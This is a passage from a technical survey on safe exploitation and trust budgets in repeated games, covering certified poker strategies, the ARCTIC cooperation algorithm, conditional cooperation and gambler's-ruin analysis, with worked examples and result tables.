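| Equilibrium | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.077 | −0.057 |
| *Floor (v′)* | −0.056 | −0.056 | −0.297 | −0.297 |

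Exploitation helped or made no difference in every row. Oddly, the agent with the crude default ended up ahead of the one with the nearly exact default against the random and error-prone opponents, probably because its floor is low. Almost any result counts as a gain over −0.297, so its budget fills quickly and it can start exploiting early, even if the opponent has made no mistakes.

The drawback appears in the third row, where the crude agent lost 0.155 chips per hand against an opponent who turned hostile after 100 hands, while the other agent did slightly better than break even. The crude agent's floor would have allowed it to do even worse, down to 0.24 chips per hand below the guaranteed value, or about 240 chips over the match. Prime-safety therefore lets an agent with a worse default risk more, so a designer who cares about the absolute size of the losses still has to improve the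 default. The designer also has to know v′. A computer can find it in Kuhn poker by checking every line of play, but in full-sized hold'em that is a huge calculation.

Other researchers have tried to make exploitation affordable in large games by recalculating only the part of the game that the players have actually reached. In 2022, Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, introduced safe exploitation search, in which a number α between 0 and 1 sets how much weight the agent gives to exploiting its estimate of the opponent rather than to the worst case. They proved that the search adds at most

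2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

to the exploitability of the best strategy available within those parts of the game. Here Δ measures how inaccurate the default is, and τ (a number this time) measures how far the estimated opponent departs from equilibrium play. With τ = 1/2 and α = 1/4 the bound is 4Δ, twice what it would be with no exploitation, and as α approaches 1/2 it grows without limit. So the guarantee is weakest against the opponents who seem the most exploitable. It also covers only a single hand and doesn't draw on past gains, though Liu and colleagues suggest that their search could do the expensive calculation that Ganzfried and Sandholm's method needs in each round.

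Two years later, Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, objected that the earlier search may fail to guarantee either safety or higher profits. They proposed "adaptation safety", which requires that adapting to its opponent not make an agent more exploitable. Like prime-safety, this permits the default's existing weaknesses but forbids adding to them.

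### How far to trust a model

A restricted Nash response, which is computed for an opponent who follows the model with probability p, is a good way to hedge against a wrong model. According to Liu and colleagues, its inventors proved that no other strategy can earn more against the model without being more exploitable. But setting p doesn't cap the loss, since the same p can lead to a small loss against one opponent and a large one against another. The agent also has to solve the whole game again whenever the model changes.

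No strategy removes the trade-off between using a belief and guarding against its being wrong. *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* (2024) studies this trade-off for an agent that has beliefs about which of several types it is facing, and compares what the agent loses by trusting wrong beliefs with what it misses by distrusting correct ones. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that believes its opponent will play Scissors could win a full point per round by always playing Rock if it is right. If it refuses to risk more than 1/3 of a point, it can win at most 2/3 of a point per round, and it can raise that limit only by risking more.

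### A certificate before every strategy

In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Boning Li and Longbo Huang make the loss limit independent of the model. Their agent may use any model it likes to propose a strategy, but before it plays the strategy it calculates the most that any opponent could win from it. It starts with an equilibrium strategy, and at set points in the match it goes through four steps:

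1. **Look for deviations.** The agent groups similar situations and counts how often the opponent takes each action in them. It compares these frequencies with equilibrium play, using confidence sequences, which are ranges wide enough to contain the true frequency at all times at once with a set probability. (Ordinary confidence intervals are valid for a single look, and an agent that checked them again and again would eventually see a pattern in pure noise.) It flags an action only if the whole range lies more than 0.10 from the equilibrium frequency. Against an opponent with fixed habits, the chance of even one false flag in the whole match is at most 5%.
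2. **Build a conservative model.** For each flagged action, the agent uses the end of the range closest to equilibrium. If an equilibrium player raises 30% of the time and the range for this opponent is 50% to 70%, the model raises 20 percentage points more often than equilibrium, not 30. Everywhere else, it plays the equilibrium strategy.
3. **Solve for a response.** The agent calculates a form of restricted Nash response to this model. It tries values of p from 0 to 0.9 and moves up by at most two steps at a time.
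4. **Certify it.** The agent searches the full game for the best reply to the complete strategy. The certificate is the amount that this reply wins beyond the opponent's guaranteed value. If it is within the agent's limit, the agent plays exactly this strategy. If not, it discards the strategy and stays at or returns to a lower p.

The certificate doesn't use the opponent model. If the model is wrong, the agent may choose an unprofitable strategy, but its expected loss per hand still can't exceed the limit, even if the opponent knows the agent's exact strategy.

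Li and Huang's main experiment used Leduc hold'em, which has six cards and two rounds of betting. Half of the 24 opponents played well except for one or two glaring blunders, and the other half made small errors throughout. The agent played ten 800-hand matches against each opponent, with a limit of 0.15 chips per hand. The table gives gains for the last fifth of each match, in chips per hand above the guaranteed value.

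| Method | Average gain | Most exploitable strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response with perfect knowledge | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Binary gate | 0.034 | no certificate |
| Half best response, half equilibrium | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with p fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Certified responses | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The binary gate plays equilibrium and tests a suspected weakness in about one hand in ten. It switches to a full best response once the winnings from these tests prove that exploiting the weakness is profitable. The certified agent gained 6.2 times as much as the gate, but this is due as much to the gate's poor performance as to the certificates. The gate often never finished its tests, and it lost money to three opponents while waiting. The certified agent captured about 18% of the gain possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent.

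The half-and-half mixture used the same model and earned slightly more, but its worst strategy had an exploitability 13.6 times the limit. A best response to a model that is close to equilibrium tends to be extreme, because many actions are almost equally good against the model and the best response picks one of them every time. Such a strategy can lose about 4 chips per hand to an opponent who figures it out, and playing it half the time only halves the loss. A restricted response hedges at each decision, and at p = 0.5 its exploitability never exceeded 0.143.

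That fixed setting did nearly as well as the certified agent and also stayed within the limit, but nothing would have stopped it from going over. In a smaller test, p = 0.7 went over by 65%.

Li and Huang also played the agent against opponents designed to trap it. One calculated a perfect reply whenever the agent changed its strategy. The most it won in any hand was 0.063 chips in expectation, exactly the certificate's limit at that point. Without the limit, the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand. Another opponent pretended to be weak, then turned on the agent as soon as it tried to exploit the weakness. Against this opponent, the certified agent lost 0.009 chips per hand on average, and the unlimited one lost 1.25. The researchers audited 36,000 hands across Leduc hold'em, a larger version of Leduc, and the bluffing game Liar's Dice, and found no violations within a tolerance of 0.005.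 Since the limit follows from the mathematics, the audit mainly shows that the program implements it correctly.

The agent's main difficulty was collecting enough evidence. It needs about 1,000 observations to confirm that an opponent takes an action 28% of the time rather than 10%, but 800 hands gave it only 40 to 155 for each kind of situation. With a detector better suited to long matches, it confirmed weaknesses in one of the 12 opponents whose play was slightly off after 800 hands, five after 2,400 and seven after 5,000. In the larger version of Leduc, it gained nothing from three opponents who made blunders worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

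The certificates are quick to compute in these small games. In Leduc, one takes about 3 milliseconds, while the strategy it checks takes 6.6 seconds. But the method has to search the whole game for each certificate, and Li and Huang leave an approximate version for full-sized poker to future work.

### Paying for certified risks out of past gains

The limit of 0.15 chips per hand doesn't depend on earlier results, so the permitted losses add up to 120 chips over 800 hands and 750 over 5,000. The agent lost much less than this in the tests, but the guarantee doesn't rule out larger losses to a more patient opponent.

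We can try to combine the certificates with a trust budget. The agent would play a new strategy only if its certificate were within both the per-hand limit and the current budget. After each hand, it would update the budget with the pessimistic calculation above. The budget could then never fall below zero, which would cap the total loss, as in the simple games.

For this to work, the agent would have to compare the certificate with the budget before every hand. Li and Huang's agent reconsiders its strategy only six times in 800 hands, at points up to 160 hands apart. At 0.15 chips per hand, the agent could lose 24 chips over 160 hands, far more than a typical budget. The comparison takes almost no time because the agent already knows both numbers, and the agent can return to its equilibrium strategy as soon as the budget is too small.

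Small errors would matter more in a running account of gains. The agent's equilibrium strategy and the game value it uses as a reference are both approximations. An error of 0.005 chips per hand is negligible next to a limit of 0.15, but the account could be off by 4 chips after 800 hands and 25 after 5,000, and the agent might risk gains it never made. It would have to subtract the largest possible error after each hand or accept a slightly lower floor, as in prime-safety.

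The agent would also need a stricter way to handle hidden cards. Li and Huang's program spreads each observation over all the cards the opponent might have held. This is reasonable for modeling the opponent, where a bad guess only reduces profit, but in the trust budget a bad guess would allow the agent to lose money.

The hardest problem is probably that the strict method gives the agent so little credit. As in the Kuhn poker example, an agent that is beating its opponent may find that its budget doesn't grow or even runs out, and it would receive very small credits for an opponent's slight weaknesses spread over many situations. An initial allowance of 15 chips would help, because the agent could play at the full limit for 100 hands even if it received no credit, and its total expected loss could never exceed 15 chips. But it might still have to stop exploiting an opponent it was beating.

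An agent with a scarce budget must decide when to spend it. In *SafeAdapt-Poker*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give their agent a fixed budget for a whole session. The budget shrinks whenever the agent departs from its default, and it never refills. Before each decision, the agent estimates whether a departure is too risky and what it could gain by saving the budget for later. In tests where the best opportunities came late, it captured 78% of them, compared with 63% for a version that ignored the future.

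This budget measures how much the agent's action probabilities differ from the default's, so the same departure uses the same amount of budget in a small pot as in one ten times the size. The agent also estimates its risk with a learned model, so it has no guaranteed minimum result against an opponent unlike those it has trained on. To turn the session budget into a trust budget, Hu and colleagues would have to measure it in expected chips, deduct each strategy's worst-case loss, and refill the budget when the opponent makes a mistake.

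## Can the same rule build cooperation with a stranger?

In poker and rock-paper-scissors, an agent predicts its opponent's next move and stakes its trust budget on the best response. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this procedure never leads to cooperation. If the agent cooperates with probability α and the partner with probability β, the agent's expected payoff is

1/4 + 3/4 β − 1/4 α.

The agent earns the most by setting α to zero, whatever β is. An agent that plays the best response to its prediction therefore defects even when it is sure that the partner will cooperate, and even if its budget could cover a hundred betrayals. It will cooperate only if it expects that cooperating now will change what the partner does later.

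### Looking one round ahead

*Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games* (Damer and Gini, 2017) extends McCracken and Bowling's Safe Policy Selection (SPS) to general-sum games, in which one side's gain need not be the other's loss. Its method, Restricted Stackelberg Response with Safety (RSRS), has two settings, a prediction weight w and a risk factor r. The agent assumes that the partner will move as predicted with probability w, and will otherwise know the agent's strategy and do whatever is best for itself. The risk factor r is the trust budget, which the agent updates as in SPS. Among the strategies that can lose at most r, the agent picks the one with the highest expected payoff under these assumptions.

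The method helps when the partner is selfish but not hostile. In the Traveller's Dilemma, each player names a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower of the two. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 1 extra and the other loses 1. The agent can guarantee itself 1 by naming 1, and if both players do so, neither can gain by switching. But if the agent always names 10, a selfish partner's best replies are 9 and 10, which leave the agent with at least 8. A hostile partner would name 1 and leave the agent with 0, so the agent risks only the 1 it could have guaranteed itself.

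In Damer and Gini's experiments, RSRS did well in this game against a selfish partner who knew its strategy, while SPS gradually dropped to naming 1. Against a hostile partner, RSRS used up its budget and returned to the guaranteed value, which a version without the budget never did.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, RSRS always defects. It looks only one round ahead, and a selfish partner defects in that round whatever the agent does. *Safe Equilibrium* (Ganzfried, 2022) proposes a solution that also leads to defection. Each player assumes that the others are rational with a set probability and may do anything otherwise. A rational partner also defects in a single round, so the agent has no reason to cooperate however high it sets that probability.

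Damer and Gini also warn that a budget may not limit risk at all if the partner has a punishing move that hurts the agent whatever the agent does. Suppose the partner in the Prisoner's Dilemma could also sabotage the agent and leave it with −1. The guaranteed value would drop to −1, and every strategy would count as perfectly safe because none could do worse. An ordinary betrayal, which leaves a cooperating agent with 0, would count as a gain of 1 and increase the trust budget. Damer and Gini do not use SPS in such games.

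### Cooperation as an investment

Roman and colleagues take a longer-term view, treating cooperation as an investment that gives the agent back more than it risked if its partner cooperates in return.

They don't work through an example, but we can derive one from their payoffs. Subtracting the guaranteed 1/4 from the formula above shows that each round changes the agent's surplus by

0.75β − 0.25α.

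The agent gains three times as much from the partner's full cooperation as it loses by fully cooperating itself. Suppose the agent starts with an allowance of 0.01 and always uses its whole budget, so that α is four times the budget, up to a maximum of 1. The partner defects in round 1 and then copies the agent's level of cooperation from the round before.

| Round | Trust budget | Agent's level (α) | Partner's level (β) | Change in surplus |
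|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | +0.03 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | +0.09 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.36 | 0 | −0.09 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | +0.27 |
| 7 | 0.27 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 1 | +0.73 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.08 | −0.19 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 1 | 1 | +0.50 |

The budget triples every two rounds until it is large enough for the agent to cooperate fully in round 7. From round 10 onward, both sides cooperate fully. A budget of zero would normally mean ruin, but here the partner has yet to respond to the last investment.

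Over 100 rounds, the agent's expected total is 71.05, compared with 74.25 if it had cooperated fully from the start. This difference of 3.20 stays the same however long the relationship lasts. Against a partner who always defects, the agent loses 0.01 in the first round and nothing after that, while an agent that cooperated unconditionally would lose 25.

This growth depends on the partner seeing how much the agent is cooperating. This may be possible in trade, where a buyer can pay for 4% of an order in advance. But if cooperation is all or nothing, a level of 0.04 means the agent cooperates four times in 100. In the other 96 cases, a partner who copies actual moves sees a defection and defects too, and the budget stays at zero. Spending the allowance more slowly doesn't help, because an agent that may lose at most 0.01 on average to a defector can make the first cooperative move with a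 probability of at most 0.01/0.25, or 4%. Roman and colleagues' theory assumes the partner has this information, since the agent's imagined partner can see its intended mixed strategy.

An agent with an allowance of 0.25 can risk one full cooperative move, but so can the much simpler tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. In this Prisoner's Dilemma, tit-for-tat never falls more than 0.25 below the guaranteed total. It loses at most 0.25 on its first move. Each later cooperative move also loses at most 0.25, and follows a cooperative move by the partner that brought in at least 0.50. Tit-for-tat therefore gives the same guarantee as a trust budget of 0.25 without having to track gains and losses.

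The trust budget has two advantages over tit-for-tat. A single mistaken defection can lock two tit-for-tat players into a long series of retaliations, while an agent using a trust budget keeps cooperating if it has enough surplus to cover the loss. Tit-for-tat's guarantee also depends on the payoffs. If an agent loses more by being betrayed than it gains by exploiting a cooperative partner, a partner who alternates between defecting and cooperating can make tit-for-tat lose more and more, while the trust budget still caps the loss.

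### Beliefs about an unknown partner

The agent in the worked example spends its whole budget by assumption. To make cooperation follow from the agent's beliefs instead, Roman and colleagues use what they call policy-conditioned beliefs. An ordinary belief gives the probabilities of the partner's moves, whereas a policy-conditioned belief p is a function that takes the agent's own strategy σ and returns the strategy the agent expects the partner to play against it. The best response is the σ with the highest expected payoff against p(σ).

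Both players move at the same time, so the agent's strategy can't affect what the partner does in that round. Roman and colleagues call these beliefs a mathematical convenience that lets them describe hostile and friendly partners in the same terms. They combine two such beliefs.

Under the adversarial belief, p<sup>A</sup>, the partner plays whatever strategy is worst for the agent. The agent's best response to this belief is a safe strategy, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma means always defecting.

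The cooperation-promoting belief, p<sup>C</sup>, has a threshold x. If the agent cooperates with probability x or more in the current round, it expects the partner to cooperate at a level β<sup>+</sup> in all later rounds. If it cooperates less than that, it expects the lower level β<sup>−</sup>. Roman and colleagues work out when cooperating is better than defecting under this belief. With the payoffs used here, their condition reduces to

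α/4 ≤ 3/4 × (β<sup>+</sup> − β<sup>−</sup>) × (γ + γ² + … + γ<sup>n−1</sup>),

where n is the number of rounds and γ is the discount factor, the weight that the agent gives to a payoff one round later. The left side is what cooperating costs now, and the right side is the value of the extra cooperation the agent expects in return. If the partner would switch from never cooperating to always cooperating, a single further round is enough to make cooperation worthwhile, provided that γ is at least 1/3.

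The agent then mixes the two beliefs:

p = (1 − ε)p<sup>A</sup> + εp<sup>C</sup>.

The trust budget is ε. When ε is 0, the agent assumes the worst, and as ε approaches 1, it stops guarding against an adversary. Roman and colleagues prove that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the best response to this mixed belief is ε-safe, meaning that even against an adversary the agent gets at least the guaranteed value minus ε. Under the mixed belief, the agent expects at least the guaranteed value, because a safe strategy would already give it that much. Replacing the mixed belief with the purely adversarial one can lower its expected payoff by at most ε.

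### The ARCTIC algorithm

Roman and colleagues named their algorithm after the paper's title, *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, or ARCTIC for short. Before the first round, the designer supplies the guaranteed value v and chooses the threshold x and the partner's assumed current level of cooperation, β. The algorithm sets β<sup>+</sup> to 1, β<sup>−</sup> to 0 and ε to 0. In each round, the agent then does the following:

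1. It mixes the adversarial and the cooperation-promoting belief in the proportions 1 − ε and ε.
2. It finds the strategy that does best under the mixed belief.
3. It draws a move from this strategy and plays it, while the partner makes its own move.
4. It updates the budget: next ε = ε + (expected payoff against the partner's move − v), but never more than 1.

The last step is the same as in Ganzfried and Sandholm's Risk What You've Won in Expectation, except for the upper limit. ARCTIC needs a limit because ε is also the probability weight in step 1. The limit also helps the agent keep its gains. After 50 rounds of full mutual cooperation, an agent without the limit would have a surplus of 25 and could tolerate 100 betrayals in a row, while an ARCTIC agent can tolerate only four.

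Roman and colleagues rely on Ganzfried and Sandholm's result for the algorithm's safety, but that result holds only if the exploitability of the agent's strategy in each round is within the budget. Step 2 doesn't ensure this when the agent takes future rounds into account. Roman and colleagues set γ to 0.9 in their simulations, so in a long match the discounted future rounds add up to almost 9, and the condition for cooperating becomes α/4 ≤ 6.75ε. Taken literally, this allows an agent with a budget of 0.04 to cooperate with certainty and risk 0.25.

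The proof of ε-safety assumes payoffs between 0 and 1, but the total over many rounds has a much wider range. Roman and colleagues note that the guarantee weakens in proportion to that range. A designer can restore it by capping α at 4ε in step 2, which is the limit in the worked example.

### How much cooperation a small risk can buy

Safety and cooperation conflict most at the beginning. A perfectly safe agent never cooperates first, and an agent that wants the most from a cooperative partner should cooperate fully at once. Roman and colleagues show in their Proposition 5 that the conflict fades over a long match. They consider a partner who defects until the agent cooperates and then responds in proportion. Against this partner, an ε-safe agent can increase its level of cooperation by at most about a factor of Φ per round, where

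Φ = (1 + √(1 + 4C)) / 2 and C = d / stake.

Here d is how much the partner's full cooperation adds to the agent's payoff. The agent reaches full cooperation after I rounds, where I is log(1/ε) / log Φ, rounded up. (If the match is shorter than that, I is the length of the match.) The proposition says that over T rounds the agent's total V must fall short of the best possible total V* against this partner by at least

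(I/T) V* − dε (Φ<sup>I+1</sup> − 1) / (Φ − 1).

The first term is what full cooperation would have earned during the first I rounds, and the second is a credit for partial cooperation in those rounds. V* grows in proportion to T, so (I/T)V* doesn't depend on the length of the match once it exceeds I. A smaller ε delays full cooperation only slightly because I depends on the logarithm of ε.

In the worked example, d is 3/4 and the stake is 1/4, so C is 3 and Φ is about 2.30, but the budget in the table grew by a factor of only √3 (about 1.73) per round. Φ is larger because the proof assumes that the agent's payoff is at most the guaranteed value plus d times its previous level of cooperation. That limit includes the benefit of the partner's cooperation but doesn't subtract what the agent loses by cooperating. In the bound, each new budget is the current budget plus three times the one before.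 In the table, the agent has already used its current budget to cooperate, so its new budget is only the second term.

For an allowance of 0.01, the formula happens to be right: it predicts full cooperation after six rounds, which matches the table. This is partly because the proof makes a second simplification that works in the opposite direction. It starts the agent at a cooperation level of 0.01, although an allowance of 0.01 permits a level of 0.04. With an allowance of 0.0001, the formula gives 12 rounds, but the agent needs 16.

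Roman and colleagues say that an ε-safe agent can match the bound exactly against at least one possible partner, but only if the agent loses nothing by cooperating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always lowers the agent's own payoff. Their main conclusion still holds if the partner can see and copy small amounts of cooperation. The gains grow exponentially, though more slowly than the formula implies, and making the allowance a hundred times smaller delays full cooperation by only ten rounds.

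### Experiments with trained agents

Roman and colleagues first simulated the algorithm in matches of 100 rounds, with 5% of actions chosen at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the ARCTIC agent soon cooperated at rate x with tit-for-tat and with an agent that acted only on the cooperation-promoting belief. Cooperation between two ARCTIC agents grew more slowly, and the agent hardly cooperated with a pure defector.

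They then trained neural networks to behave the same way. To give a network the right belief, they made the belief true during training. A training partner received the sum of both players' rewards if the agent had cooperated enough, and otherwise only its own reward. The network received the current value of ε as its input, and the threshold x was 0.5. After training, they moved the agents to the ordinary game, where each partner received only its own reward.

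The second game is the Stag Hunt. Mutual cooperation gives each player 1 and mutual defection gives each 1/4. If only one player cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3/4. Cooperation is therefore the best move when the partner is more likely than not to cooperate, whereas it is never the best move in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The guaranteed value over 100 rounds is 25 in both games, while full mutual cooperation gives each player 75 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 100 in the Stag Hunt. The table shows the trained ARCTIC agent's average scores with an initial allowance of 0 and of 1.

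| Partner | Prisoner's Dilemma, 0 | Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 | Stag Hunt, 0 | Stag Hunt, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another ARCTIC agent | 34.12 | 45.35 | 27.02 | 73.36 |
| Cooperative agent | 57.84 | 56.23 | 93.52 | 94.56 |
| Ordinary learner | 24.83 | 24.65 | 94.31 | 95.19 |
| Adversary | 24.82 | 24.64 | 24.85 | 24.60 |

The Stag Hunt shows the value of the limit most clearly. Two ordinary learners playing each other scored 99.53 each, but an ordinary learner playing the adversary scored 0.13. When two ARCTIC agents with an allowance of 1 played each other, they scored about 26 points less each than the two ordinary learners did, but an ARCTIC agent with that allowance lost almost nothing to the adversary.

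In Prisoner's Dilemma self-play, the agents achieved 18% of the possible gain from 25 to 75 without an allowance and 41% with an allowance of 1. But the threshold of 0.5 requires only half as much cooperation, and two agents that each cooperate half the time score 50. Of the gain from 25 to 50, the agents achieved 36% without an allowance and 81% with one.

Two ARCTIC agents without an initial allowance should score exactly 25, because each waits for a surplus before it cooperates and neither provides one. The trained agents started cooperating because neural networks make mistakes. When one of them cooperates by accident in the Prisoner's Dilemma, its partner gains a surplus of 3/4, enough for three full cooperative moves. In the Stag Hunt, the same accident gives the partner only 1/2, which may partly explain why self-play there barely rose above 25. An initial allowance lets agents start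 cooperating without relying on such accidents.

The same kind of mistake probably explains why the agent scored 24.82 against the adversary when it should never have fallen below 25. A pure defector gives the agent no surplus to risk, so the exact algorithm would have defected in every round. Each cooperative move lowers the agent's score by 0.25, so a shortfall of 0.18 corresponds to about 0.7 such moves per match. The adversary's score of 25.56 supports this, because the adversary gains 0.75 each time the agent cooperates, and 0.7 such moves would bring its score to about 25.5.

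The loss is tiny, but it shows that the algorithm's guarantee does not carry over to a network that imitates it. The network was given its budget, but nothing stopped it from risking more. With the allowance of 1, the agent lost 0.36 to the adversary, well within the limit. This allowance covers four full stakes, which the agent could lose at any point in the match, although Roman and colleagues describe it as adding risk only in the first round.

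*Cooperation in Games* (Damer, 2019) found the same deadlock between cautious agents in a different setting. The agents play a new, randomly generated game each round, so no action has a fixed label such as "cooperate". Each agent has an attitude, which is the weight it gives its partner's payoff relative to its own. An attitude of 0 means indifference to the partner's payoff, 1 means that both payoffs count equally, and −1 means that the agent cares only about the difference between them. The agents estimate each other's attitudes from the moves they see.

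Two agents that merely match each other's attitude never start cooperating, since each waits for the other. Damer solves this with an agent that adopts an attitude 0.1 higher than the one it sees in its partner, up to a maximum of 1. Two of these agents raise their attitudes in response to each other until both cooperate fully. The extra 0.1 serves the same purpose as an initial allowance, but no account limits how much the agent can lose through it in total. A partner who never reciprocates can keep benefiting, although Damer expects the effect on the agent's score to be small.

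Attitudes could also help with a problem that ARCTIC does not solve. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs both the guaranteed value and a clear notion of cooperation, which are harder to obtain in larger environments. Cooperative agents may also cooperate in different ways, so their designers would have to agree on one or build agents that can adapt.

### Judging a partner by results

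Sometimes the agent can't see what its partner did at all. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Consequentialist Conditional Cooperation in Social Dilemmas with Imperfect Information*, designed an agent for this case that looks only at its own rewards. They train a cooperative policy, which maximises both players' total reward, and a selfish one. The agent cooperates as long as its average reward so far is above a threshold, and otherwise plays selfishly:

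threshold = (1 − s) × (average reward when both cooperate) + s × (average reward when only the agent cooperates).

The number s sets how lenient the agent is. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two averages are 0.75 and 0, so the threshold is 0.7125 when s is 0.05.

The threshold depends on what full cooperation would bring, whereas a trust budget depends on what the agent could secure alone. This makes an agent that uses the threshold much less forgiving. After 50 rounds of mutual cooperation, it accepts three betrayals before defecting, while an ARCTIC agent would accept four and an agent with an unlimited trust budget would accept 100. The agent using the threshold also stops cooperating with a partner who takes an unfair share, such as one who leaves it an average of 0.30 per round, while a trust budget would keep growing.

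To get the agent to cooperate again, the partner has to raise the agent's average reward, for instance by cooperating while the agent defects. Right after the third betrayal, one such round is enough. Peysakhovich and Lerer call this "giving flowers to apologize".

Peysakhovich and Lerer prove two results about long matches, provided that average rewards settle over time regardless of how the match began. With a cooperative partner, both players' average rewards approach the level of full cooperation. A partner who keeps the agent's average reward below the threshold ends up with no more than they would have got from mutual defection. Neither result limits how much the agent can lose before it reacts, and Peysakhovich and Lerer say they have no general guarantee against an adversary who wants to destroy value.

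In Fishery, one of the test games, two agents fish on opposite sides of a lake and cannot see each other's actions. A young fish is worth 1 to the agent that catches it. If that agent spares it, the fish swims to the other side, matures, and is worth 3 to the partner. Agents cooperate by sparing young fish, and each can tell only from its own catch whether the other is cooperating. The conditional cooperators maintained cooperation with cooperative partners and soon stopped pure defectors from fully exploiting them.

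The researchers also tested the method in a version of the video game Pong where a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2, so both do best if nobody scores. They compared it with approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT), which estimates how much a partner gains from each selfish move, then defects long enough to cancel that gain. In a "risky" version, the other player has a one-in-ten chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2. The table shows three measures: the agent's score with a copy of itself, its score against a defector compared with what it would get by defecting too, and how much more a partner earns by cooperating with it than by defecting.

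| Game and strategy | With itself | Against a defector | Partner's gain from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong: always cooperate | 0 | −18.4 | −12.3 |
| Pong: conditional cooperation | 0 | −4.6 | 3.3 |
| Pong: amTFT | −1.6 | −5.2 | 2.6 |
| Risky Pong: always cooperate | −0.7 | −23.6 | −12.8 |
| Risky Pong: conditional cooperation | −0.2 | −12.2 | −5.7 |
| Risky Pong: amTFT | −3.6 | −3.1 | 2.5 |

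In ordinary Pong, the reward-based agent did slightly better than amTFT on every measure, although it needs far less computation. In the risky version, it lost 12.2 points to a defector, and partners earned more by defecting than by cooperating. The agent judges its partner by actual rewards, so it may not notice a defector until it suffers one of the rare large losses. The rule of staking actual winnings in zero-sum games has a related flaw, because winnings depend on luck as well as on how well the other side plays. Using expected payoffs solves the problem in both cases, but the agent can calculate them only if it sees what the other player did and knows the odds.

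Peysakhovich and Lerer conclude that a good agent will need to consider both a partner's actions and the results of those actions. A trust budget could help such an agent because it limits the total loss when either kind of evidence is misleading. The agent would still need to know its worst-case loss, which in Fishery depends on actions it never sees.

### Work since 2021

There is no known direct successor to ARCTIC. The closest recent research on cooperation between learning agents either measures something other than total loss or trains agents to resist exploitation without guaranteeing that they will.

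Some researchers are looking for a better way to measure regret. External regret, the usual measure, is the difference between what an agent earned and what the best single action would have earned against the same moves by its partner. Suppose two tit-for-tat players cooperate for 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and earn 75 each. Constant defection against 100 cooperative moves would have earned 100, so each player has a regret of 25. But a tit-for-tat partner would have responded by defecting, so a player who defected throughout would have earned only 25.75. Because external regret ignores this response, an agent that tries to minimise it learns to defect.

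*Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) defines a regret that takes the partner's reactions into account. By this measure, two tit-for-tat players have almost no regret per round in a long match. The researchers show that an agent can't always keep this regret low unless the influence of past moves on later play is limited. In their experiments, minimising this regret led to more cooperation in games such as the Stag Hunt. However, low regret only means the agent missed few opportunities, and a hostile partner can still push its total payoff below the guaranteed value.

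The methods in *Best of Both Worlds* cap that loss, but their guarantees apply to zero-sum games. Those methods compare the agent with fixed strategies, so they would also steer it towards defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Other researchers train agents to resist exploitation. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a robust agent as one that stops cooperating once it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) has a similar aim for interactions where cooperation is a pattern of behaviour over time instead of a single move. A robust agent may learn to react quickly, but the definition sets no limit on how much it can lose before it has enough evidence.

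*Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies* (2026) measures exploitation during training. Its objective rewards an agent for its payoff with cooperative partners and includes a measure of how much a pool of adversarial strategies gains at the agent's expense. The objective also accounts for harmful coordination with a collusive partner and damage to outsiders, both of which a trust budget ignores. The exploitation measure is an average over the pool, so one adversary's failure can offset another's success. It also leaves out any adversary whose strategy isn't in the pool, whereas a trust budget limits the loss to any partner.

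## How likely is the trust budget to run out?

A trust budget limits what a dishonest partner can take, but it can also make an agent give up on an honest one. Even an honest supplier sometimes loses an order. If that happens several times near the start, the agent may use up its initial allowance and stop trusting before it has gained much from the relationship. A larger allowance makes this less likely, but it also lets a dishonest partner take more. To choose the allowance, the designer has to estimate how likely the budget is to run out.

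The mathematics comes from a gambling problem that Blaise Pascal posed in 1656. Christiaan Huygens published a version of it the following year. Suppose a gambler has k coins and bets one per round, winning a coin with probability p and losing one with probability q = 1 − p. To go broke, the gambler must at some point fall from k coins to k − 1, then from k − 1 to k − 2, and so on down to zero. Each of these falls has the same probability, r, because the bets never change. The chance of ever going broke is therefore r<sup>k</sup>.

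The next bet determines r. If the gambler loses it, the fall is complete. If the gambler wins it, there are now two coins to lose instead of one. This gives

r = q + pr²,

which has the solutions 1 and q/p. If p is above 1/2, the answer is q/p. Otherwise r is 1, and the gambler is certain to go broke against a casino with unlimited money, however many coins there were at the start.

Sørensen (2012), in *Repeated zero-sum games with budget*, points out that a player with an edge who wants to avoid going broke should turn down an offer to double every bet, even though doubling would double the average winnings per round. With p = 0.6, ten coins and one-coin bets, the chance of going broke is 1.7%. With two-coin bets, the same money covers only five losses, and the chance rises to 13%.

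### Two steps up, one step down

An agent that has to trust first, such as a buyer who pays in advance, is in a similar position. Suppose it risks 0.25 each time, using the payoffs from the Prisoner's Dilemma. If the partner reciprocates, the agent gains a net 0.50, and if not, it loses the 0.25. When the agent doesn't trust, it gets only the guaranteed value, so it can't refill an empty budget.

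Measured in stakes, the budget goes up by two or down by one. If the partner reciprocates with probability 0.6, independently in each round, then

r = 0.4 + 0.6r³,

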